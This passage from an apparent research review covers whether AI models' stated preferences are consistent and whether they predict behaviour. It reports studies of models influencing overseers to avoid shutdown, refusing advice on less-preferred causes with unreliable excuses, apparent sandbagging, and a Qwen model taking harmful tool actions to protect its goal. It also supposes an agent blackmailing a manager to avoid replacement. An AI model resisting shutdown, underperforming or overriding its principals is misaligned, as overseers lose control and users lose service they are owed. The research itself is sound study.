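| Grid agent (A2C) | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Language model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.966 |

In 1,000 test questions, the language model chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times. The grid agents were less balanced. With two run lengths, a neutrality of 0.75 means a split of about 79 to 21.

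A model can get a full usefulness score and still collect less than it could. Suppose a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers a coin worth 4. The language model gets full marks if it takes the first coin whenever it chooses a short run and the second whenever it chooses a long one. But if it chooses each length half the time, it collects 3 on average, while a model trained with the ordinary reward collects 4. Thornley expects agents that follow his general rule to be useful in the everyday sense too, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

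The most relevant experiment gave language models the chance to avoid shutdown by influencing a human overseer. Models with the ordinary reward did so in 91% of 100 scenarios, and models with the new reward did so in 47%. That is a large improvement, but 47% is also about the rate that random choice would produce. These models may have treated the question as another choice between a short run and a long one, and so resisted shutdown at random, which Thornley expects competent agents to avoid. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether their training also produces agents that obey Thornley's rule when the length of a run is uncertain.

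### Putting the shutdown instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about completeness with a different argument. They model a robot that helps a person and must infer what the person wants from their choices. The robot always does best to leave the person in charge if the person chooses rationally, but if the person makes mistakes, the robot has reason to defer only if it tracks its uncertainty about what the person wants.

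Developers commonly train language models by asking people to pick the better of two answers. Someone who cannot rank the answers still has to pick, and may pick differently the next day. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot that assumes people have complete preferences will treat this as irrationality, which weakens its reason to defer to them. They conclude that the robot has to allow for gaps in people's preferences.

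Their proposal for shutdown gives up a different axiom, continuity. Suppose a robot gets 100 points for obeying a shutdown instruction and adds them to the points for its task. A task worth 101 points is then enough to make it disobey, and raising the 100 only means that the task must be worth more. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want obedience to count for infinitely more than the task whenever the person has asked for a shutdown. The robot would compare its options first on obedience and consider the task only to break ties. Utilities of this kind are called non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

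They acknowledge that a robot would find such a ranking hard to learn from examples of people's preferences. An agent that ranks gambles this way would also give up any amount of progress on its task to remove the slightest chance of disobeying, so it might spend all day checking whether anyone had asked it to stop.

### How a forced choice would misrepresent such an agent

Suppose a researcher tested Thornley's agent for consistency without knowing how its preferences worked. The options are a short run with two coins, a short run with four coins and a long run with four coins. The agent always prefers four coins to two on the short runs, and splits 50–50 whenever the long run is an option.

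The agent never chooses the worse short run over the better one. Reading 50% as indifference would imply that the short runs are equally good, because each would be exactly as good as the long run. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues use gives 50% only when two options have the same mean, so it cannot fit these answers well, and a researcher could easily put the poor fit down to noise.

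If the researcher records one answer per pair, counting cycles could make the agent look no better than a model that answers every question at random. A cycle appears whenever the agent happens to pick the two-coin short run over the long run, and the long run over the four-coin short run. That happens a quarter of the time, and the random model produces cycles at the same rate.

Yet the agent does not breach the transitivity axiom, because it neither prefers the long run to a short one nor is indifferent between them, so no chain of preferences links them. It also passes the mixture test that Song and colleagues used, because its percentages match those of an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to rank every long run above every short run or the reverse, and both rankings are transitive. It fails their other test, weak stochastic transitivity, because that test treats an even split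 as meaning that each option is at least as good as the other.

The ladders that Ajayi and colleagues built would penalise it too. If all seven steps of a ladder were short runs and the fixed outcome were a long one, the win rate would be about 50% at every step, and chance would almost certainly produce a dip somewhere.

A tester could distinguish this agent from an indifferent one by improving one of the options and asking again, as with any preference gap. Offering two runs of the same length would distinguish it from a noisy agent, which would waver between them when Thornley's agent would not. Without these checks, a developer who selected models for high consistency scores might discard the ones built to accept shutdown. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, treat firmer choices as a sign that completeness is emerging, and by that measure this agent's preferences would look less developed.

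### Signs that current models are less orderly

The warning view matters most if models already have stable goals about their own future. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) looked for such goals in eight models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Each model was told to maximise its points in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five scenarios, choosing 3 also brought a penalty: shutdown, deletion, more human oversight, restricted capabilities or less computing power. In a sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The penalty or reward ranged in intensity from 0 to 10, and each model answered 50 times at each level.

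A model that weighed points against shutdown should choose 3 to earn the points when the threat is mild, and give them up when it is severe. Mikaelson and colleagues found a statistically significant link between the severity of the threat and the model's choice in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario. They judged that only five combinations showed a meaningful trade-off, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

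This is evidence against a strong and general drive for self-preservation in those models, but only weak evidence that their preferences are disorderly. The models were instructed to maximise points, so a model that always chose 3 was following its instructions. An agent that puts its instructions ahead of its own survival would be perfectly consistent and show no trade-off. A model that avoided 3 at every intensity could also show no trade-off, for the more worrying reason that it puts its survival ahead of its instructions.

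Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a broader question: when models fail, do they fail in the same way each time? They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model's error has a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance, which comes from answers that differ between attempts. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has only bias. Hägele and colleagues calculated the share of total error that came from variance. A model pursuing the wrong goal should have a low share, because it would keep making errors in the same direction.

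Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The random share of the models' errors rose as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder problems take longer, which could explain part of the rise, but longer attempts also had a higher random share than shorter attempts at the same problem, with similar accuracy. Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt when asked about its own disconnection.

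Among the Qwen3 models, which range up to 32 billion parameters, the random share of error fell with size on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, systematic error fell faster than random error. The networks seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

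Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But random error can become a larger share of a model's total error even as it shrinks. If a small model has 40 units of systematic error and 20 of random error, and a larger model has 10 of each, the random share has risen from a third to a half even though the random error has halved. Developers can also reduce random error by averaging. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the random error fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An agent often cannot do this, because some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

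Most of their tasks also had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had aimed the models at roughly the right target. They distinguish systematic error that comes from a model failing to do what its training rewarded from systematic error that comes from the training rewarding the wrong thing. More capable models should make less of the first kind and less random error, but the second kind would remain. They worry that it would come to dominate wherever developers specify the training goal badly.

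## The view that consistency says little by itself

Some philosophers and AI researchers think people read too much into a high consistency score, whether they see coherence as a condition of trust or as a warning sign. They argue that almost any behaviour can count as consistent if it is described suitably, and that some sensible behaviour fails the tests.

### A utility function for anything

When Grace argued that losses push agents towards coherence, she was replying to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who had pointed out how little it takes to count as maximising expected utility. Call the complete record of what an agent observes and does a history. For any agent at all, define

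$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in history } h \text{ is what the agent would do at that point} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Take a program that answers A to every question. Someone asks it to choose between a kayak (A) and a pet parrot (B), and then asks again with the letters swapped. There are four possible histories:

| First answer | Second answer | What the program chooses | Utility |
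|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | kayak, then parrot | 1 |
| A | B | kayak, then kayak | 0 |
| B | A | parrot, then parrot | 0 |
| B | B | parrot, then kayak | 0 |

The program produces the first history, which has the highest utility available. This is true whichever questions come up by chance, because the program always answers A and the history gets a 1. The construction even covers a robot that twitches at random, if its random numbers count as observations.

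A utility function can also describe the agent that paid three coins to trade its apple for a quince, then a pear, then the same apple again. If that round of trades has a utility of 1 and everything else has 0, the agent got exactly what it wanted. Similarly, a child who pays to ride a carousel ends up where they started without being cheated.

None of this makes the program dangerous. If someone switches it off, the resulting history still gets a 1, because the program does nothing when it is off, and the history records that. By contrast, a system that worked out how many times it would type A this year and acted to raise that number would have a reason to stay on. In Shah's construction, the utility function is an observer's summary of the behaviour and plays no part in producing it.

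Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that knowing an advanced AI maximises expected utility tells us little about its goals or how it will pursue them, because even an "agent" that does nothing maximises some utility function.

### Who decides what counts as an outcome

One reply is that no consistency test allows utility functions like this. In a forced-choice test the outcomes are things like kayaks and parrots, and a kayak is the same outcome whether it is labelled A or B. The only utility function over prizes that fits the program gives them all the same utility, which is how Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers. Adding a coin to whichever option is B rules that out too. The program turns the coin down every time, so it cannot be maximising any utility function that depends only on prizes and increases with coins.

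The reply works, but the restriction comes from whoever wrote the test, not from the axioms, and it can affect the verdict. For example, a robot might spend the night moving between three halls of a museum, changing halls every ten minutes and using some battery each time. In the first hall it chooses the second over staying put, in the second it chooses the third, and in the third it chooses the first.

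If an outcome is the hall the robot is in, these choices form a cycle, and the robot is wasting its battery to end up where it started. The cycle disappears if an outcome is instead how long each hall has gone unchecked, because the robot always chooses the option that keeps the longest gap shorter. When it gets back to the first hall, it last checked the third hall 10 minutes ago and the second 20 minutes ago. Staying another 10 minutes would leave the second hall unchecked for 30 minutes, whereas moving there keeps the longest gap at 20.

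The second description is better because the museum wants its halls checked. For a robot that was supposed to deliver a parcel, the same tour would be a fault. So the tester has to know what the agent is for before judging whether its movements are consistent. A description can also be too detailed. If outcomes include the exact time, the robot never faces the same choice twice, and no behaviour could count as a cycle.

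One option is to treat two histories as the same outcome when nobody who trains, buys or competes with the agent cares about the difference. An owner cares about coins but not about letters, so the program that turns down coins is making a mistake that its owner has reason to correct. This preserves the claim that there is pressure towards consistency, but the prediction now depends on what developers and customers want, and much less on the theorem.

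Predictions of dangerous behaviour need a similar restriction. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. If someone ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a three in four chance that the agent must stay on to reach the best one. This suggests that agents with many different goals would have a reason to avoid shutdown. But the reasoning assumes that utility depends on outcomes and that every ranking of them is equally likely. Neither assumption helps with the utility function of the program that always answers A.

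### Looking for goals in simple agents

If some utility function fits every agent, a more useful question is what kind fits best. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to measure this by comparing three ways of producing a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every state:

- choose the actions at random;
- assign random rewards throughout the environment, and find a policy that is nearly the best for them;
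- do the same, but put almost all the reward in a few places.

Xu and Rivera regard policies from further down the list as more goal-directed, since an agent that can earn a reward in only a few places has to plan its way there. Their measure compares two of these methods. It divides the probability that the more goal-directed method would produce a given policy by the probability that the less goal-directed one would. If both methods are equally common to begin with, and $p$ is the probability that the policy came from the more goal-directed one, this ratio is

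$$G = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A policy with an 80% chance of coming from the more goal-directed method therefore scores 4.

To estimate $p$, they trained a classifier on 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. They used the best policy for half of the problems and random actions for the other half. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose to stay in the same state. Policies the classifier rated goal-directed stayed put less often and kept more states within reach, as one would expect of an agent that keeps its options open.

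They also trained copies of Llama 2 7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token of the solutions, and others from only one or ten tokens chosen at random, to roughly imitate rare rewards. A second classifier, which read the copies' internal activity, could tell them apart, and it still ranked them correctly when they had trained on a different set of problems.

The small decision problems are the better evidence because the researchers knew which policies were best for some reward. The language model experiment shows that training on few tokens leaves traces inside a model, but a model can carry those traces without having a goal. The difficulty about outcomes also applies to the measure, since the score depends on which methods Xu and Rivera chose to compare and where they allowed rewards to be.

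### The last apple

Shah's construction makes strange behaviour look consistent. The economist Amartya Sen, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), addressed the opposite problem, where reasonable behaviour looks inconsistent. He called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused", because judging whether choices are consistent requires referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

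His best-known example is a dinner guest looking at a fruit basket. If there is one apple left, she takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. If there are two, she takes one. This breaks a standard consistency condition, under which someone who chooses an option from a menu should also choose it from any shorter menu that contains it. The guest chooses an apple from "nothing, this apple or that apple" and declines the same apple from "nothing or this apple", even though she is following one rule throughout. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses the example in detail.

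An AI agent can be in the same position. Suppose an assistant handles a company's invoices and may pay one only after a manager has approved it. Its screen always has a "wait" button and a "pay" button, and once a manager signs, a third button appears that opens the signed approval. The assistant waits when there are two buttons and pays when there are three, so, like the guest, it chooses "pay" from the longer menu and rejects it on the shorter one. An assistant that paid every invoice without checking for approval would satisfy the consistency condition.

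Bossert and Suzumura show how to take such rules into account. They represent a norm as a list of forbidden choices, each consisting of a menu and an option that the agent may not choose from it. For the invoice assistant, the list has one entry: "pay", when the menu is "wait or pay". Write $C(S)$ for what the agent chooses from menu $S$, and $A(S)$ for the options that the norm leaves open. The agent's choices are rational, given the norm, if there is a single preference relation such that

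$$x \in C(S) \iff x \in A(S) \text{ and } x \text{ is at least as good as every } y \in A(S)$$

The assistant passes the consistency test because it prefers paying to waiting whenever it is allowed to pay. The guest passes too, because she would rather have an apple than nothing.

This is open to the same abuse as Shah's construction. Bossert and Suzumura put no limit on where a norm comes from, though they do not suggest that every norm is a good one. Someone who writes the list after watching an agent could forbid everything it did not choose, and then any behaviour would pass. So the list has to be written before anyone watches the agent. For an AI agent this is often possible, because its developer or the company that uses it has already written down what it may do.

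A tester can then check whether the agent is following the rule or merely reacting to the number of buttons:

| Buttons on the screen | Approved? | Assistant that follows the rule | Assistant that reacts to a third button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, pay | No | Waits | Waits |
| Wait, pay, open signed approval | Yes | Pays | Pays |
| Wait, pay, open calendar | No | Waits | Pays |

Only the third row can distinguish the assistants. The same approach shows why Sen's argument does not justify the behaviour reported in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where models changed their choice between two investment portfolios when offered a third that was worse than both. No norm makes it wrong to choose a portfolio just because a worse one is also available.

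### When a menu or a phrase carries information

In another of Sen's examples, the guest learns something from the menu. Someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest would never take the cocaine, but the offer changes what they believe about the house, and so changes their choice between tea and staying at home. Bossert and Suzumura explain that the guest is choosing between consequences, and "tea in a house where people take cocaine" is a different consequence from "tea in a house that is presumably free of it".

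The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie make a similar argument about wording. Two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still give a listener different information, because speakers have reasons for choosing one over the other. If a technician tells a maintenance agent that a backup battery is "half charged", the agent will probably infer that the battery is filling up and leave it alone. If the technician says "half drained", the agent will infer that the battery is running down and order a replacement. A flip rate would count the different responses as an inconsistency, although the agent has read both messages correctly.

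Tversky and Kahneman's own account of equivalence allows for this, because the maintenance agent would not see the two messages as descriptions of the same problem, even on reflection.

This argument excuses a model only if someone chose the wording, that person knew something the model did not, and the model's choice changes in the direction the hint supports. It would not excuse an agent that ordered a new battery when told the old one was "half charged" but did nothing when told it was "half drained".

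Many of the features that sway language models carry no information about the options. A model can't learn anything about an investment from its label, A or B, if a researcher assigned the letters, or from its position in a list that a program shuffled. It also has little left to infer from the wording when the question gives all the relevant figures. The purchasing agent that kept switching couriers knew how many parcels in 100 each one delivered on time, so it learned nothing new about them when the broker changed the wording from "on time" to "late". At most, it could have learned that the broker wanted to sell another switch.

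When a model's answers change with the wording of a test question, it is sometimes unclear whether the model is making a mistake. Researchers usually pick the wording at random or generate it from a template, but the model may not have this information. It has learned from text written by people, who choose their words for a reason, and it may be treating the question as if a person had phrased it. That would explain the change in its answers, and it could even be a good habit in conversation. To test this explanation, a researcher could tell the model that a coin toss decided the wording, or show it both versions together. If its answers still depended on the phrasing, this explanation would not justify the change.

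### Two agents with perfect scores

Suppose a test has sensible outcomes, allows for norms, and uses rewordings that carry no information. Imagine two agents that give the same values, from 0 to 10, to ordinary outcomes such as kayaks and mild recessions. One agent adds 100 points to any outcome in which it did what its overseer asked, and the other adds 100 points to any outcome in which it did not.

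An overseer tells each of them to abandon a task that is worth 10 points if completed and nothing if abandoned:

| | Stop | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always defers | 100 | 10 |
| Agent that never defers | 0 | 110 |

Two agents can both maximise expected utility even if only one of them will ever stop when told to. Neither will have preference cycles or gaps, or change its answer when someone rewords a question, so both will get perfect scores on consistency tests.

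This holds beyond the example. Reversing all the preferences of any perfectly consistent agent produces another perfectly consistent agent. The reversed preferences still form a ranking, and they still obey continuity and independence, because the new agent maximises the expected value of $-u$ where the original maximised that of $u$. A score that depends only on how an agent's answers fit together must therefore be the same for both.

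Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, makes the separation explicit. One can assess a decision maker against an answer key, or one can ask whether its choices agree with each other, and an agent may do well on either without doing well on the other. Helzner measures the second kind of success with a number $\alpha$. If option $i$ has expected utility $EU_i$ by the agent's own lights, the probability that the agent chooses it is

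$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\alpha \, EU_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha \, EU_j}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows it comes closer to always taking the best option. With two options worth 1 and 0, an agent with $\alpha = 2$ takes the better one 88% of the time. The agent that always defers and the agent that never does would both have a very high $\alpha$.

In Helzner's simulations of choices under uncertainty, realistic amounts of data gave a good estimate of $\alpha$ but left the agent's beliefs and values poorly determined. An agent may take a bet because it thinks it will probably win or because it badly wants the prize, so its beliefs and values are hard to separate. A tester could therefore learn that an agent is steadily pursuing something and still be unsure what it is.

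Those who value consistency tests can reply that the same answers also show what an agent prefers. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, could not have estimated how GPT-4o traded off lives in different countries if its choices had been chaotic. On this view, a high score shows that an agent has a ranking worth examining. That is a fair reason to run the tests, but it means the information about safety is in the ranking rather than the score.

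Ajayi and colleagues' ladders go slightly further, because their score depends on content. An agent with reversed preferences would fail, since it would choose an outcome less often as the outcome improved. The test can detect this only because the researchers decided beforehand which version of each outcome was better. Sen thought every judgement of consistency needs an outside standard of this kind.

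Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use other evidence to predict what an AI will do, such as how its developers trained it and which kinds of system are likely to succeed in the market. They would judge it by standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. They also doubt that coherence across every subject is desirable. A coding tool may need consistent preferences about code and no preferences about anything else, and they expect such limited tools to be safer than an agent that ranks every possible state of the world. A test with questions about both software bugs and asteroid strikes could give the coding tool a low score because of limits its designers wanted.

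## Do preferences stated in a test guide what a model does?

The warning view depends on a model acting on the ranking that researchers extract from its answers. If GPT-4o placed its own wellbeing above that of many people only when forced to choose between A and B, there would be little to worry about. The trust argument also depends on test preferences carrying over to behaviour, because it treats choices in a test as evidence about choices elsewhere. Researchers have checked this by measuring a model's preferences and then observing what it does in a separate task.

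### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models from two developers, which they do not name. They chose 72 entities that a person might donate to and asked each model which it preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs, five times per pair. They turned the answers into a ranking with the Elo rating system used in chess. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities in a single reply. The two rankings agreed closely for every model, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

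They then started fresh conversations and measured four kinds of behaviour, without ever telling the model to act on its preferences:

- Advice: the model told a user which of two entities to donate to, or how to divide $100,000 among 36 of them.
- Refusals: models often declined to recommend an entity, so the researchers repeated the request up to 100 times and counted the attempts.
- Reading comprehension: the model answered yes/no questions about a passage. The prompt said that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a particular entity.
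- Agentic tasks: the model used tools to answer research questions or solve hacking challenges, again to win money for an entity.

| Behaviour | Link with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two entities | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to advise | Correlation of 0.57 to 0.83, with more refusals for less-preferred entities |
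| Reading accuracy | Positive in two models (0.55 and 0.64), weakly negative in one (−0.24), none detected in two |
| Success on agentic tasks | None detected |

The refusals could affect ordinary users, who would not know that a model was less willing to discuss some causes than others. The reasons models gave were also unreliable. When the prize would go to an entity it ranked low, one model was more likely to object that answering a reading question would be cheating.

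The effects on accuracy were tiny. The model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy answered 88.9% of questions correctly for the entities it liked least and 89.5% for those it liked most, a difference of about 64 questions out of 9,427. The agentic tests could not have detected an effect that small. Each model attempted 16 hacking challenges five times for each of its five most preferred and five least preferred entities, or 400 attempts per group. If a model solved about 80% of them, the success rates for the two groups would have to differ by five or six percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

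All five models had almost equally consistent preferences, but their accuracy changed in different directions, so the consistency score did not predict which models would do better work for the entities they preferred.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Heavy training to be helpful may override a model's preferences when a user needs a correct answer. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations from the training text, strong enough to settle a choice between two names but too weak to affect how well the model does a task. The first explanation is more worrying, because the preferences could affect behaviour wherever the training to be helpful is weaker.

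### Offering a model what it prefers

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested effort more directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They used the Thurstonian method to fit utilities to seven models' forced choices between outcomes. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, so the models had orderly rankings.

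Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one piece for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better, seeing each pair in both orders but not the outcomes at stake. If preferences worked as incentives, the pieces written for preferred outcomes should have been judged better more often.

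They won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

A result like this could arise even if preferences did motivate the models. The judges might be unable to tell good writing from slightly better writing, the models might already be writing as well as they can, or they might ignore the sentence about the prize. Zhou and Ackerman ran other comparisons to check:

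| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| High-ranked outcome or funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The plea for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect the difference. Even the chance to save 1,000 lives did not produce better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes did not help, nor did letting the models reason before writing.

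The harmful causes address the third possibility. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to reject, and removed any refusals before judging. The remaining pieces were worse than those written for no cause. So the models did not simply ignore the prize, and they sometimes did worse work without refusing. This looks like sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, though the experiment cannot show that the models intended it.

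This result shows that the contents of a request can affect how well a model works, which could be a safety problem if a model misjudged a legitimate task as harmful and did it badly without saying so. It does not show that a low utility makes a model write badly, because the harmful causes did not come from the models' own rankings. Training against harmful requests may be enough to explain the result.

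The confidence interval around the main result of 51.2% also runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, and more than half of the original 8,400 comparisons ended in ties, so the test could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Slama and colleagues found in reading accuracy. But a preference with such a small effect would not do much to motivate a model at work.

### Value priorities and risky choices

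In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that preferences can warn of danger. They gave models 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system learns that another AI has been falsifying its results, but reporting this would halt medical trials that are helping dying patients. Each action upholds some of 16 values, such as truthfulness or care. When a model chose an action, the values behind that action scored a win over those behind the other, and the researchers used Elo ratings to turn the wins into a ranking.

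Risky behaviour was more common in actions supported by some values than by others. Actions that truthfulness supported were 0.22 times as likely to involve seeking power as those it did not support, while for creativity the ratio was 2.89. These ratios are weak evidence about the tested models because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas, decided which values supported each action, and labelled the risky behaviours. They may partly reflect Claude's own associations between ideas.

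Chiu and colleagues compared how 28 models ranked values with the models' published scores on HarmBench, which measures how well models resist automated attempts to make them help with crimes and other harmful acts. Models that ranked privacy, truthfulness or respect higher tended to resist better (correlations of 0.51, 0.43 and 0.40). Those that ranked sustainability, learning or care higher tended to resist less well (−0.55, −0.49 and −0.48). The other ten values had no significant correlation with resistance.

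The dilemmas did not include requests like those in HarmBench, so the rankings predicted behaviour outside the test. But the preferences they reflect may not have caused that behaviour. A developer that trains a model heavily to refuse dangerous requests may also train it to protect people's privacy, and both kinds of training would affect the scores. Slama and colleagues point out that the comparison is between models, so it does not show that a single model's behaviour depends on its preferences.

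The forecasts also relied on the contents of the rankings, not their consistency, and those rankings came from choices in detailed dilemmas. When Chiu and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, the resulting rankings had correlations of −0.12 and −0.32, respectively, with those from the dilemmas. Both models ranked privacy 14th out of 16 when asked directly, but first in the dilemmas.

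Part of this mismatch comes from forcing models to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 24 models, but let them answer the direct questions with "depends" or "equal preference". They left those replies out of the rankings. The rankings then matched most models' choices in the dilemmas more closely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

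When models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, many did, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. That setting is closer to real work, where an agent can often ask for guidance or wait. A ranking based on forced choices could therefore predict what a model would do when it had to act, without showing that it would usually prefer not to act.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting a model's stated ranking into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This did not reliably make its choices match the ranking, and it made the Claude models' choices match less well. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* that a measure of models' values sometimes predicted their behaviour on ordinary chat questions, but not consistently.

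### Carrying preferences from one game to another

In a dilemma, nobody responds to the model's choice. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied games in which the result also depends on a partner. They gave three open-weight models from the Gemma, Muse and Qwen families 15 standard tests of preferences, such as dividing money with another person or paying to help the environment. Each model also played three games, about contributing to a common fund, preventing a shared loss, and using a resource without exhausting it.

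The researchers described preferences in both settings with the same utility function. Apart from a constant that sets the scale, it is

$$U = \theta_m\bigl[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\bigr] - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E$$

Here $X$ is the model's payoff, $Y$ is its partner's, and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The parameters $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ are the model's weights on money, equality and the environment, and $\theta_a$ is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's payoff.

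Suppose that a token paid into a common fund returns 0.6 tokens to each player. Contributing a token costs the model 0.4 tokens overall and gives its partner 0.6. If money is all that matters and $\theta_a$ is 0.5, the contribution is worth $0.5 \times (-0.4) + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.1$, so the model should contribute. If $\theta_a$ is 0, the contribution is worth −0.4, so the model should keep the token.

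The models were less generous in the games than the standard tests suggested. In the tests, all three gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own, but in the games the estimated weight on the partner's payoff, $\theta_a$, was close to 0. The models also cared less about the environment in the games than the tests had suggested. The difference persisted in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning cannot fully explain it.

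Choices in one game were a better guide to choices in another. Abels and colleagues fitted the weights together with several habits of decision-making, such as how often a model looked only one round ahead, repeated its last move or chose at random. They gave each model written personas, such as one that cares only about its own earnings, and used the fitted values to predict its play in a different game. The predictions usually identified the model's choice at least as well as a benchmark that was given the persona's intended priorities and assumed perfect planning.

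This is good evidence that something carries over, but it may not be the model's own preference. The persona's instructions were in the prompt for both games, so some of the agreement may come from following the same instructions twice. The partners also played by rules the researchers had announced in advance, which most real partners don't do.

### Why advice follows the ranking and effort does not

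A model that names one entity when asked "Which of these do you prefer?" will probably name the same one when asked "Which of these should I donate to?", because the two questions are almost the same. The link between stated preferences and behaviour weakens as the task looks less like the test. Dividing a sum of money among entities still involves ranking them, but answering a question about a passage does not, and the correct answer doesn't depend on which entity gets the prize.

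A model that ranks causes will write a better essay for the one it prefers only if it also treats the outcome as a reason to work harder. People often work harder for outcomes they prefer, which is why an employer can use a bonus as an incentive, but a forced choice does not test whether a model does. A model could give perfectly consistent answers about which outcome is better and still write every essay in the same way.

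Preferences can strongly affect which tasks an agent chooses to work on. Wang and colleagues had models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that the models strongly avoided questions whose honest answers the asker would not want to hear. The models also chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. An agent with these preferences could leave unwelcome problems until last without doing any job badly. The experiment did not measure whether the models did worse on tasks they disliked.

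A test and a task can both involve choosing and still not be much alike. The standard tests poorly predicted choices in the games that Abels and colleagues used. One possible reason is that a request to divide money calls to mind ideas about fairness, while a game with a partner calls to mind ideas about winning. If so, the best evidence about how an agent will choose at work is how it has chosen in similar work.

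### What the writing experiments leave open

The null result on writing quality removes one reason to think that models pursue the outcomes they rank highly, but it is only weak evidence about which actions they would choose when a goal was at stake. An agent can choose to do serious harm without writing unusually well. For example, it could blackmail a manager in an ordinary email to stop the company replacing it.

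The experiments also left out conditions that might matter for deliberate harm. Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and say they did not measure sandbagging directly. Most of the writing experiments also ran without reasoning. The prizes were things like lives saved and new policies, not the survival of the model or of a goal it was pursuing. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of cost.

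Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested a case closer to the one that worries safety researchers. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a goal that it could protect only by doing something harmful. Beforehand, they asked it which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and fitted a scale to each set of answers. Together, the scales explained more than half of the variation in how the model resolved conflicts not used for fitting. It was more likely to cause harm when the goal was more important and more likely to refuse when the harm was more severe.

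They then let the model act. The probability it gave the harmful option in a forced choice almost perfectly predicted whether it went on to use a tool to carry out the harm. Adding a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse but largely preserved the ranking of the conflicts by risk. This link between choice and action is much stronger than the one between preferences and writing quality, though the action followed directly from the choice and therefore closely resembled it.

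The link is harder to see when an agent has to discover the conflict for itself, for example by reading through a mailbox. The rate of harmful actions then fell, mostly because the model often finished without either causing the harm or refusing to. Jaipersaud and Creager separate the two parts of the rate:

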